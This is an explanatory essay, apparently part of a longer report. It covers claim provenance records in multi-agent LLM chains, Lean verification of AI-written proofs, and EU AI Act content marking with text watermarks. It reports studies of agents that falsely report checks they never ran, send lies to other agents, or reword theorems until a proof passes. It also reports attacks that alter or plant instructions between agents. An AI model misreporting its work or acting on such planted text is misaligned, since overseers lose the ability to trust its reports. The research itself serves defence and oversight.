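Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* lists a similar check, in which an agent audited the code authors submitted. If the agent runs the code and gets the numbers in the paper, it has tested the calculation against something other than the paper's own text. The data could still be invented, and to rule that out, someone would have to trace them to their source or repeat the experiment.

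## Records of source and support carried with each claim

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether language models that pass on a claim also pass on the label describing its support. They sent unsupported claims through five agents, either as plain text or as a record of each claim's source and support. The claims changed far less when sent as records, though this seems to be largely because the agents copied them. In the chain of five different models, about a third of the records were damaged at some stage.

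### The claims and their records

The claims came from FEVER, a set of 185,445 statements for checking against Wikipedia. Cao and Dou used only statements that FEVER marks "not enough info", meaning the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. They ran each claim three times. The percentages in their tables fit 1,500 runs of the mixed chain, so they probably used 500 claims.

Every agent had the same task, to write a "concise verified summary" for the next agent, but none received any new evidence to verify it with. In the plain-text version, each agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the other version, it received a record and had to return the claim together with all the other fields. For an invented claim about a film, the record that reaches the third agent might look like this:

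| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The film won three awards. |
| Support status | Not enough information |
| Source | FEVER |
| Evidence | None that supports or contradicts the claim |
| History | Passed on twice, by Qwen and then by Gemma |

A program checked whether each agent had returned a readable record with the right status, source, evidence and history. It compared these fields with what the agent had received, and did not check whether the claim was true.

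### Five agents with and without records

To check whether a claim had changed, Cao and Dou used a small model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. They counted an output as equivalent to the original claim if each followed from the other. If the original was "The film won three awards", then "The film won three awards in 2002" would count as expanded, because it implies the original but adds a date.

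The table shows the outputs of the fifth agent. The same-model columns are averages over five chains, each built from a different model.

| | Same model, plain text | Same model, records | Five models, plain text | Five models, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
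| Contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Original claim lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

In the same-model chains with plain text, the first agent caused most of the loss. Only 74.73% of the claims were still equivalent after one step, and the other four steps together lowered that share by another 12 percentage points. Presumably a model changes little in a summary that it wrote itself.

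In the mixed chain, each model rewrote another model's text. The share of equivalent outputs was still 79.27% after the third agent, Llama, but dropped to 41.60% after the fourth, Mistral. Cao and Dou ran the models in only one order, so the drop may have happened because Mistral summarised poorly or because the earlier agents left it with text that was easy to misread. With records, the mixed chain did almost as well as the same-model chains.

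### Copying instead of summarising

Cao and Dou also measured how far each output's meaning had moved from the original claim, as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings. In the mixed chain with records, this distance was 0.000 for each of the first three agents, Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Even a faithful paraphrase normally scores above zero, so these agents must have returned the claims almost word for word.

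An agent filling in a form with five fields may treat the claim as one more field to copy. If so, the support status and evidence fields did not make the agents more careful, and a form without them would have worked just as well. Cao and Dou have not tested such a form, and leave the effect of the separate fields to future work.

Copying is useful when the next agent needs the claim unchanged, but most chains exist to produce something new from their inputs. The Analyst in the financial chain had to calculate a growth rate from Boeing's costs. That growth rate is a new claim, so a record could preserve the cost figure perfectly and still contain nothing about what supports the growth rate.

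The scoring also counts an unsupported claim as a success if it arrives unchanged. If an agent wrote "There is no evidence that the film won any awards", the program would probably not count this as equivalent to the original claim, although a reader would be better informed. The request for a "verified" summary may have encouraged some plain-text agents to make such corrections. Nobody checked any of the claims in either version. With the records, nearly all the unsupported claims arrived intact, and the benefit to a reader depends on the label that came with them.

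### Doubt in the wording

The five models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger models might keep plain text closer to the original. But somewhat larger models also lose information about support when it exists only in the wording. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. The models included Llama 3.3 70B and low-cost versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. On average, each changed the expressed certainty in 30–49% of its outputs, and most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it.

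In one example, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding. The paraphrase dropped the "possible" and attributed the finding to the disease. One version of Claude 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences when it paraphrased them once, and of 40% when it did so five times in a row. A language model rated the certainty, and its ratings matched human readers' consensus better than the average reader's did, but the readers agreed only weakly with each other.

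The verifier at the end of a chain cannot recover doubts that were left out of the text it receives. In an example from *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), the verifier receives a polished comparison without the earlier uncertainty that should have prompted a closer look. A separate status field avoids this problem if each system passes it on with the claim.

### How many records stay complete

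In the same-model chains, the share of complete records at the five stages was 90.51%, 84.32%, 91.92%, 93.57% and 91.45%. Each figure covers a single step, because the program compared an agent's record with the one the agent had received. If failures were independent and nothing restored a damaged record, the share that stayed complete throughout would be

0.9051 × 0.8432 × 0.9192 × 0.9357 × 0.9145 ≈ 0.60

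The failures were probably not independent, since one model may have caused most of them. The share could be as high as 84% if the same runs failed every time, or as low as 52% if no run failed twice.

For the mixed chain, this assumption hardly affects the answer. The first two agents returned every record complete, and Llama and Granite failed in well under 1% of runs. Mistral returned only 64.60% complete, so between 64.2% and 64.6% of runs had a complete record at all five stages. The final agent's score of 99.93% does not reflect this loss. Granite may have accurately copied records that Mistral had already damaged, or the software may have given it a fresh copy. Cao and Dou warn that the score does not mean the record was intact throughout, but they don't explain how the score recovered.

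### Keeping the record outside the model

The software that runs the agents can keep the record so that the model doesn't have to reproduce it. The software already has most of the information, because it gives each agent its documents and receives what the agent sends back. It can store the record in a database, give the model the claim with an identification number, and attach the record to the output afterwards. The model then has to return only the number. If the number is missing, the software can mark the sentence as having no known source, whereas if the model writes the claim's status itself, a wrong status looks the same as a right one.

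Stronger models would copy records more reliably, but they still damage documents they handle repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models change a document and then reverse the change. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into files by expense type and then merged them again. After 20 such steps, the documents handled by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost an average of about 25% of their content. Copying a five-field record is much easier than rearranging a ledger, but a database can copy the record without any errors.

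Commercial-scale research tools lose records too. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems in which several agents search the web and a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, writes a report with citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the statement matched the orchestrator's input, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the input had no citation to begin with.

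Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid information without a citation and gave it original extracts from the web pages instead of the other agents' notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by about 5 percentage points. The gain is modest, and the model that classified the errors agreed exactly with human annotators on only 76% of 50 test sentences. Still, supplying original extracts follows the same principle as the database, because the software delivers the source text and no agent has to restate it.

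Software can't fill in every field in a claim's record. If an agent combines two claims into one sentence, a log shows which claims it received but not whether they justify the sentence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do and what evidence they rely on, classifies entries in a record by how they came about. Software can log an entry while the agents run, a person or a model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it. Declared entries are the weakest. Software can never simply log support, because somebody has to judge whether the evidence justifies the claim.

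A cautious design would therefore reset the status to "not checked" whenever an agent changes a claim's wording. The growth rate the Analyst calculated would start with that status even if someone had confirmed both years' costs. This produces many unchecked claims, but it prevents a new claim from being marked as confirmed because an old one was.

The status also has to affect what happens next, but a model may act much the same whatever the status is. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' actions when the same statement came from a trusted or an untrusted source. Across 450 tasks, changing the source changed the action in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence, and in 1.7% where it supported that evidence. These figures don't show which actions were right, but they suggest that a label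 alone rarely changes an agent's behaviour. A fixed rule in the software, such as holding back every report that contains an unchecked figure, would apply however the agent responded to the label. Such a rule acts on the label, whereas the gates in the financial chain tested the figures themselves.

### Cited, relevant and supported

An entry in the evidence field does not guarantee that the evidence supports the claim. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes several relations between evidence and claim that a citation can hide. The laptop question from the beginning illustrates three of them. If the assistant's answer links to the travel budget policy, a citation is present. If the linked passage deals with spending thresholds, it is relevant. It supports the answer only if it allows an exception for contractors, but the passages the system retrieved were about employees.

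*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences in reports by 14 models that searched the web. A program tested whether each link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the results for three of the 14 models.

| | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
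| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

The figures in the last column may be too low. The scoring applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the model meant it only for the last one. It also judged each source separately, so a claim that needed two sources together could fail against each one. But these rules probably can't explain why GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% when it could use search and other tools up to 150 times instead of twice. More searching gave it more material to mix up, while its links still worked and the pages it cited were still relevant.

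A program that only tests links would therefore give GPT-5.4 a perfect score. A record needs a separate field for each of the three relations, and the support field should name whoever made the judgement.

Wang and colleagues add contradiction and omission to the list. If the assistant leaves out another clause of the policy that excludes contractors, everything in the evidence field could still be accurate, and checking the cited passage would not reveal the omission. Even when a passage fully supports a claim, someone still has to judge whether the source is reliable, as with the hot-dog ranking.

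### What a signature proves

Anyone who can change a message between two agents can also change the record inside it. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The sender's software computes the signature from the exact text and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If even one character changes, the check fails. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true.

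Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both halves of this in *Signed but Not Safe*. In their chain, one agent read a user's request and listed its mandatory requirements. Software signed the list, other agents worked out a decision, and the software compared that decision with the list. The software held the signing key, so no model could use or leak it.

In one test, an attacker rewrote a requirement on its way to the other agents, for instance by relaxing a threshold. Without signatures, 79.2% of the resulting decisions broke the user's original requirements, because the software checked the decisions against the altered requirements, while with signatures none did. These results are for Qwen3 8B, and two other models showed the same pattern.

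Chen and colleagues then planted one misleading line where the first agent would read it, before the software signed the list. The share of runs that ended in a decision against the user's requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3 8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with Gemma 4 12B. In every bad decision under this attack, the list was already wrong when the software signed it, so the signature protected the wrong list from later changes.

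Extra checks before signing blocked all the bad decisions that the planted lines had caused, but they also blocked 11% to 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues had built the checks' word lists from the same fixed phrases that the attacks used, so an attacker who chose other words might get past them.

Signatures are also awkward for agents that summarise, because a summary is a new text that the original's signature doesn't cover. The software has to sign again at every handoff. An investigator could then compare the signed versions to find the agent that turned "may" into "is". But the earlier versions have to stay attached or in storage, because a signature shows who signed a text and not what it was derived from, as *MemLineage* (2026) points out for agents' stored memories.

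Agents often exchange messages without this protection. According to Chen and colleagues, A2A, a protocol Google introduced for communication between agents, allows a signature on the card that describes an agent but has no signature field for messages.

### Records that agents write about themselves

Some of the most important entries in a record describe what the agents themselves did, such as "I checked this against the filing". When researchers traced failed runs step by step, they found that agents sometimes reported checks they had never done. Signing such a report would confirm which agent made it, but not whether the check took place.

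Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, put the objection in a phrase from criminal investigation: "the record is produced by the suspects". They have in mind investigations after an AI system has caused harm, where an agent may have written misleading explanations or someone may have removed entries from the log. Their reply is to place witnesses, programs that the agents can't control, at five points:

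- when an agent calls a language model
- when it uses a tool
- when it sends a message to another agent
- when it writes to shared memory
- when it hands over a task

Each witness signs its entries and numbers them in sequence. If entry 16 follows entry 14, somebody has removed entry 15. Signatures alone would not reveal the removal, because they only show that the remaining entries are genuine. The witnesses' record also includes what an agent writes about its own reasoning, but investigators may not treat that as evidence of what caused an event.

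Part of the design would apply directly to unsupported claims. The witness labels outside material as untrusted when it arrives, and no agent can change the label. If an agent later stores something based on that material in shared memory, and no witness has recorded a check, the system raises an alarm just as other agents could start treating the claim as established.

HANSARD is a design that nobody has built or tested. A witness records only what passes through it, so an agent that bypasses it leaves no gap in the numbering. If one company runs both the agents and the witnesses, it could falsify the whole record. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want witnesses in different organisations to confirm each other before anyone names a responsible party. They also don't know how much the witnesses would slow a system down. Existing systems seem far from this standard, since Wang and colleagues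 found no mention of signed or tamper-evident logs in the descriptions of the tracing systems they surveyed.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a smaller system with a similar idea, in which a claim such as "the refund tests passed" comes with entries from a log that the agent can't write to. The receiver rates each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never rates a claim as proven on the agent's word alone. Ghosh tried it on 926 messages, of which 712 contained a lie. The receiver rejected 626 of the lies, accepted 76 with a warning that they were unproven, and accepted 10 outright. In those 10, the sender cited a real test pass, but the code had since changed and the tests now failed. With plain A2A, the receiver accepted all 712 lies.

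Ghosh designed both the system and the test, and assumed that whoever runs the log is honest. The method also works only for events that software can observe. A log could prove that Perplexity opened the two agency blogs about the "Perspectives" update, but not that Google had released such an update.

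## Mathematical proofs checked by a small trusted program

A mathematical proof needs no evidence from the outside world. If it is written out in enough detail, a program can check every step. Mathematicians do this in Lean, a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code. A small part of Lean, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. One AI system can write a proof in English and another can translate it into Lean. If the kernel accepts the translation, a reader who understands the Lean theorem can rely on it without trusting either system.

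On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. In late November more than half of the main results still had no Lean proof. Even where one exists, it may prove a different statement from the one in the paper.

### How the kernel checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 6 has the type "natural number", which covers the whole numbers from 0 upwards. A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the theorem's statement.

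Suppose h is a proof that the square of any even number is even. In Lean, h is a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is even, and returns a proof that its square is even. If a is a proof that 6 is even, then `h 6 a` should prove that 36 is even. The kernel checks this as follows:

1. It looks up the type of h, which requires a number and a proof that this number is even.
2. It puts in 6, so the next item must be a proof that 6 is even.
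3. It works out the type of a and compares it with that requirement.
4. If they match, it gives the whole expression the type "6² is even". If a proves only that 8 is even, it rejects the proof.

A long proof consists of many such steps nested inside each other, along with a few other operations, like replacing a term with its definition. The kernel rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, so other programs can use any method to search for one. The kernel doesn't search for proofs itself or guess what an author meant.

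In the simple model of a chain, every extra step raises the chance of a wrong result. Here, an unreliable step before the kernel makes the proof more likely to fail, but doesn't make the kernel more likely to accept an invalid one. The end check in the financial chain could only flag wrong figures in a finished report, whereas Lean doesn't add a theorem unless the kernel accepts its proof.

Anyone can repeat the check. For example, *Erdos90*, published by plby, is a Lean proof of OpenAI's 2026 counterexample to a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A reader who runs it doesn't have to trust plby or the model, only the kernel. The kernel is small enough for specialists to read in full, and programmers have written separate versions of it in other languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in all of them.

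One project in Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, has AI agents build a shared library of proofs, and the kernel rechecks every contribution. Its description says that even an adversarial agent "cannot poison the library". The check does keep out invalid proofs, but an agent could still add a valid proof of a theorem with a misleading name.

### The October manuscripts

OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Many of the claims are ambitious. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, describes one manuscript's claim that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. The guide also quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

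OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions Lean versions of "many" proofs but gives no number. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported on 29 November that, according to the release, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family counts as one main result, that is about 156 of the 372. A company representative had earlier said that about 50% of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may count different things.

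OpenAI made the first withdrawals within a day. It withdrew three manuscripts after finding that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two had taken from it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, so these results presumably had no Lean proofs. In Lean, the two later papers could have used the construction only if the kernel had already accepted it or if it was explicitly stated as an assumption.

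The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that some of the changes repaired proofs and one corrected an outdated citation. Fakti reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because nobody could have read the rest in a day.

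Mathematicians have been slow to confirm results, and nobody appears to have published a count of those that outsiders have checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, Infobae reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the 722 to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

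Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Failed attempts matter much more for the unchecked results, because a proof that has passed the kernel is valid however many other attempts failed. Suppose a model attempts 3,000 problems and solves 300, and a reviewer approves all 300 correct proofs and 5% of the 2,700 wrong ones. Then 135 of the 435 approved proofs, or 31%, are wrong.

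### When a formula means something else in Lean

The kernel checks the theorem in the Lean file, but the translator may have written a different theorem from the one in the paper. Subtraction is a well-known source of such errors. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so the result is 0 whenever the usual answer would be negative, as in 2 − 3 = 0.

Consider the claim that there are positive whole numbers x and y with

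x² − 2y² = 0

In ordinary mathematics, no positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x² − 2y² = 0, because x/y would be a fraction whose square is 2, and no such fraction exists. But if the translator declares x and y as natural numbers in Lean, x = 1 and y = 1 is a solution, because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 1 − 2 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the claim is true for Lean's subtraction, and the formula still looks exactly as it would in a textbook.

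The translator can easily repair the statement by declaring x and y as integers, for which 1 − 2 is −1, or by writing x² = 2y², which avoids subtraction. Both versions are false, so the kernel will reject any attempt to prove them.

A mistranslation can also make a true theorem false. For natural numbers in Lean, a − b + b = a fails when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side equals 3. This kind of error does less harm, since no proof will succeed and somebody will look for the reason. A mistranslation that makes the theorem easier can go unnoticed because a proof can still succeed. An AI system that keeps rewording a statement until a proof succeeds is more likely to end up with an easy version than a hard one.

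Definitions can hide similar differences. A translator of the five-colour claim might represent points as pairs of real numbers. Mathlib, Lean's main library, defines the distance between two such pairs as the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances, so the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are 1 apart instead of about 1.41. Under that definition four colours are enough, and the claim is false. Mathlib has a separate type for the plane with its usual distance.

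### Unproved assumptions

A Lean file can contain gaps. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning so that people can work on unfinished files. An author can also declare any statement an axiom, including the theorem itself.

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through earlier results. It also reveals any use of `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Most of Mathlib relies on three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

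The command does not list the conditions stated in the theorem itself. If a theorem begins "for every number that is both even and odd", the author can prove any conclusion, because no such number exists. To rule this out, an auditor can ask for an example that satisfies all the conditions.

### What people have to read

An auditor can skip the proof and read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The statement of the five-colour claim fits on one line. Testing the definitions on simple cases also helps. For instance, the auditor can ask Lean to prove that the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are √2 apart. Such tests can be mechanical, but somebody has to know the right answer.

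This work is much harder when the definitions are difficult. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company gave the 1,147-page manuscript to five physicists, who kept it private because they wanted "to be convinced that it is correct". They later released the Lean code with an assessment, and then the manuscript.

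*The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, objects that the assessments of the Yang–Mills part mainly check that the Lean code matches the claims made in ordinary language. That task is limited, but it is the one the kernel can't do. The post also calls the assessments of two other parts of the manuscript highly incomplete.

An earlier post on the same blog, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, makes a more serious objection. OpenAI had described the result as part of a $1 million Millennium Prize problem. The official description of that problem excludes existence proofs by compactness unless the author also establishes properties of the limit. Such a proof shows that a sequence of approximations has some limit, but may reveal little about what the limit is like. The post argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. If so, the press release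 overstated the result, even if the Lean theorem is true and matches the manuscript.

The blog is hostile to the announcement and calls it fraudulent, but its main objection rests on a sentence quoted from the problem's official description, which readers can check.

### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

Another Millennium Prize problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. OpenAI announced on 8 September that its model had proved they can, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the Lean proof does not follow the paper.

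One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives, using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem gives the same kind of bound but is weaker, because it requires m + 5 derivatives of the other function. Elsewhere the paper bounds an effect of pressure in terms of one quantity, while the Lean version needs a second quantity and uses a different argument.

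Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hansen thinks it accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times reports. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in her own work, because the Lean proof would give her no assurance about the lemma, even though the paper came with a verified result.

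Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. The chatbot instead used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the resulting proof passed Lean's check. This does not show that the original argument was correct.

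They also prove that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve. This rules out a method that works for every text, but doesn't show how often translators fail on ordinary papers. Their examples are individual cases, and nobody seems to have measured the failure rate for the October manuscripts. Specialists could estimate it by checking a random sample, scoring separately whether each translation's main theorem and argument match the original.

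The kernel also does not check whether a result is new. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them.

### Why this works for proofs and only partly elsewhere

A complete Lean proof contains everything the kernel needs to check each step against fixed rules. The Boeing cost in the financial chain, by contrast, could be checked only against a filing.

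Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Most of the 17 hours presumably went into writing the Lean code rather than checking it. A theorem's statement is also usually far shorter than its proof, so a person can audit the statement even when the proof is too long to read.

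Many programming languages have a type checker that works on the same principle as Lean's kernel, but their types usually express much less. A type checker could stop a program from adding dollars to percentages, but it would not detect a wrong cost, because $71.2 billion and $63.1 billion are both amounts in dollars.

Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected results. They give good evidence about those inputs and weaker evidence about others. A subtraction program that passes tests on 5 − 3 and 3 − 2 may still return 0 for 2 − 3. If one model wrote both the program and the tests, it may have made the same mistake in both.

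Accountants reconcile a company's books with its bank statements. If the books record a payment of $540 as $450, the balances will differ by $90, whoever or whatever made the entry. But if the company records the right amount under the wrong customer, the balances still agree. The comparison also depends on separate records. If a program had copied the books from the bank statement, the two would match even if the bank had made a mistake.

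## Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content

Lean's kernel can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. Most texts can't be checked this way, so it can help to know at least whether a machine produced them. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. Perplexity could have used such a mark to detect that a model had written the agency blogs' articles on the "Perspectives" update. But the mark would not have shown that the update was invented, and a mark in a text is unlikely to survive when another model summarises the text.

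### Who has to mark and who has to disclose

Article 50 gives separate duties to providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. A provider must put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text that its system generates, and must provide a way to detect it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark that nobody can detect doesn't satisfy the law.

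A deployer must tell people that content is AI-generated if it is a deepfake (a realistic but artificial image, recording or video) or text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or science. The provider's hidden mark is not enough because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains for deepfakes.

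A publisher doesn't have to label a text if a person has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes checking the facts. In one of the European Commission's examples of insufficient review, an AI system writes articles, another AI system reviews and edits them, and a human editor gives them a superficial grammar check before publication. Those articles need a label. The exception also lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

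Providers don't have to mark output that passes only between machines. In the financial chain, the Researcher's figures and the Analyst's ratios could go unmarked, and only the finished report would need a mark. Source code, conversation transcripts and translations are also exempt, but summaries are not. Providers also don't have to keep a full history of where content came from.

Under the guidelines, an agent should disclose that it is an AI system at key steps, such as when it reports back. This includes cases where it relies on other AI systems' output. The person then knows she is dealing with an agent, but not which of its claims came from other machines.

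### When the duties apply

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, delays only one of the article's duties, the marking of AI-generated output, and only for generative systems already on the market by that date. Their providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Newer systems must mark their output from the start. Deployers of both old and new systems have had to disclose deepfakes and unreviewed text since August.

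Nobody has to go back and mark content generated before 2 August. But a text generated in July still needed a label if a publisher released it in September. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

### What the code of practice requires

A provider can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission has accepted as adequate. The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Perplexity and xAI were not on the list, but the law also applies to companies that haven't signed.

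The code relies on two techniques. Signed metadata is information stored alongside the content in the same file, with a digital signature. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself that people don't notice. Which of them a provider must use depends on the type of content, as a law firm's comparison, Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), sets out:

| Content | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
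| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Yes | Yes |
| Free text over 200 tokens, such as a chatbot's reply | No | Yes |
| Free text under 200 tokens | No | No |

A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens are about 150 English words. Text that is not in a file has no place to store metadata.

The rules for free text are weaker in other ways too. The code's requirement that marks withstand changes to the content doesn't apply where there is only one layer of marking. Because detection is less reliable for free text, a provider may restrict its detector to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and public authorities. A search company that wanted to test millions of pages might not get access.

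Signatories also promise to keep, as far as technically feasible, any metadata marks they find on content that their systems transform. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each company's detector. Under the code, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, either through a shared standard that sends a query to the right detector or through a public sign in the content that shows which detector to use.

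Providers may also keep a log of their system's output so that they can look up a suspicious text later. According to the law firm PLMJ, logging suits text better than fingerprinting does, but neither satisfies Article 50 alone.

### How a signed manifest works

IPTC believes that only one existing technology meets the code's description of signed metadata. This is the standard behind Content Credentials, developed by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A Content Credentials record is called a manifest. For a generated picture, it works like this:

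1. The image generator writes a manifest stating that an AI system made the picture, and usually which one and when.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and puts the hash in the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and stores it in the image file.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature, computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

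When somebody edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the earlier one, so the file carries a signed history. Changing the picture in any other program makes the check fail because the hashes no longer match.

But anyone can delete the manifest. The picture still opens, and nothing shows that a manifest is missing. Websites often delete it without bad intent, because they drop the metadata when they make smaller copies of uploaded pictures. People who have uploaded files with Content Credentials to large social networks have generally found that most networks removed the manifest or showed users nothing from it. The guidelines encourage platforms to preserve marks, but Article 50 doesn't require this of a platform that only hosts other people's content.

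This is why the code also calls for a watermark. A watermark in the pixels can survive resizing, and a detector can sometimes use it to look up a copy of the lost manifest in a database.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one. The simplest kind of watermark biases that choice. The software uses a secret key and the preceding token to sort the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, then makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. The sorting changes at every step, so no word is favoured throughout. If "awards" and "prizes" would fit equally well, and "prizes" is favoured, the software will pick "prizes" somewhat more often than usual.

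A detector with the same key repeats the sorting and counts the favoured tokens. It doesn't need the model. If the text has T tokens, g of them favoured, and a share γ of the vocabulary is favoured at each step, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of favoured tokens minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. Suppose half the vocabulary is favoured and a 200-token text contains 130 favoured tokens. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z = 30/7.07 = 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 texts without the watermark would score this high.

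If someone rewrites the text and half the excess disappears, the number of favoured tokens falls to 115 and z falls to 2.1. About 1 in 50 unmarked texts would score that high. A company that tested a million human-written pages would wrongly flag about 20,000 of them at a threshold of 2.1, compared with fewer than 20 at a threshold of 4.2.

More text makes up for a weaker mark, but z grows only with the square root of the length. With half the excess per token, the detector needs 800 tokens to bring z back to 4.2.

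Running more detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a search company runs 20 providers' detectors on each page, with a threshold that gives each one a 1 in 50 chance of a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, a human-written page has a 33% chance of setting off at least one detector. With a threshold of 1 in 50,000, the chance is 0.04%. The code's plan for a sign that points to the right detector would therefore reduce false alarms as well as the work of checking each page.

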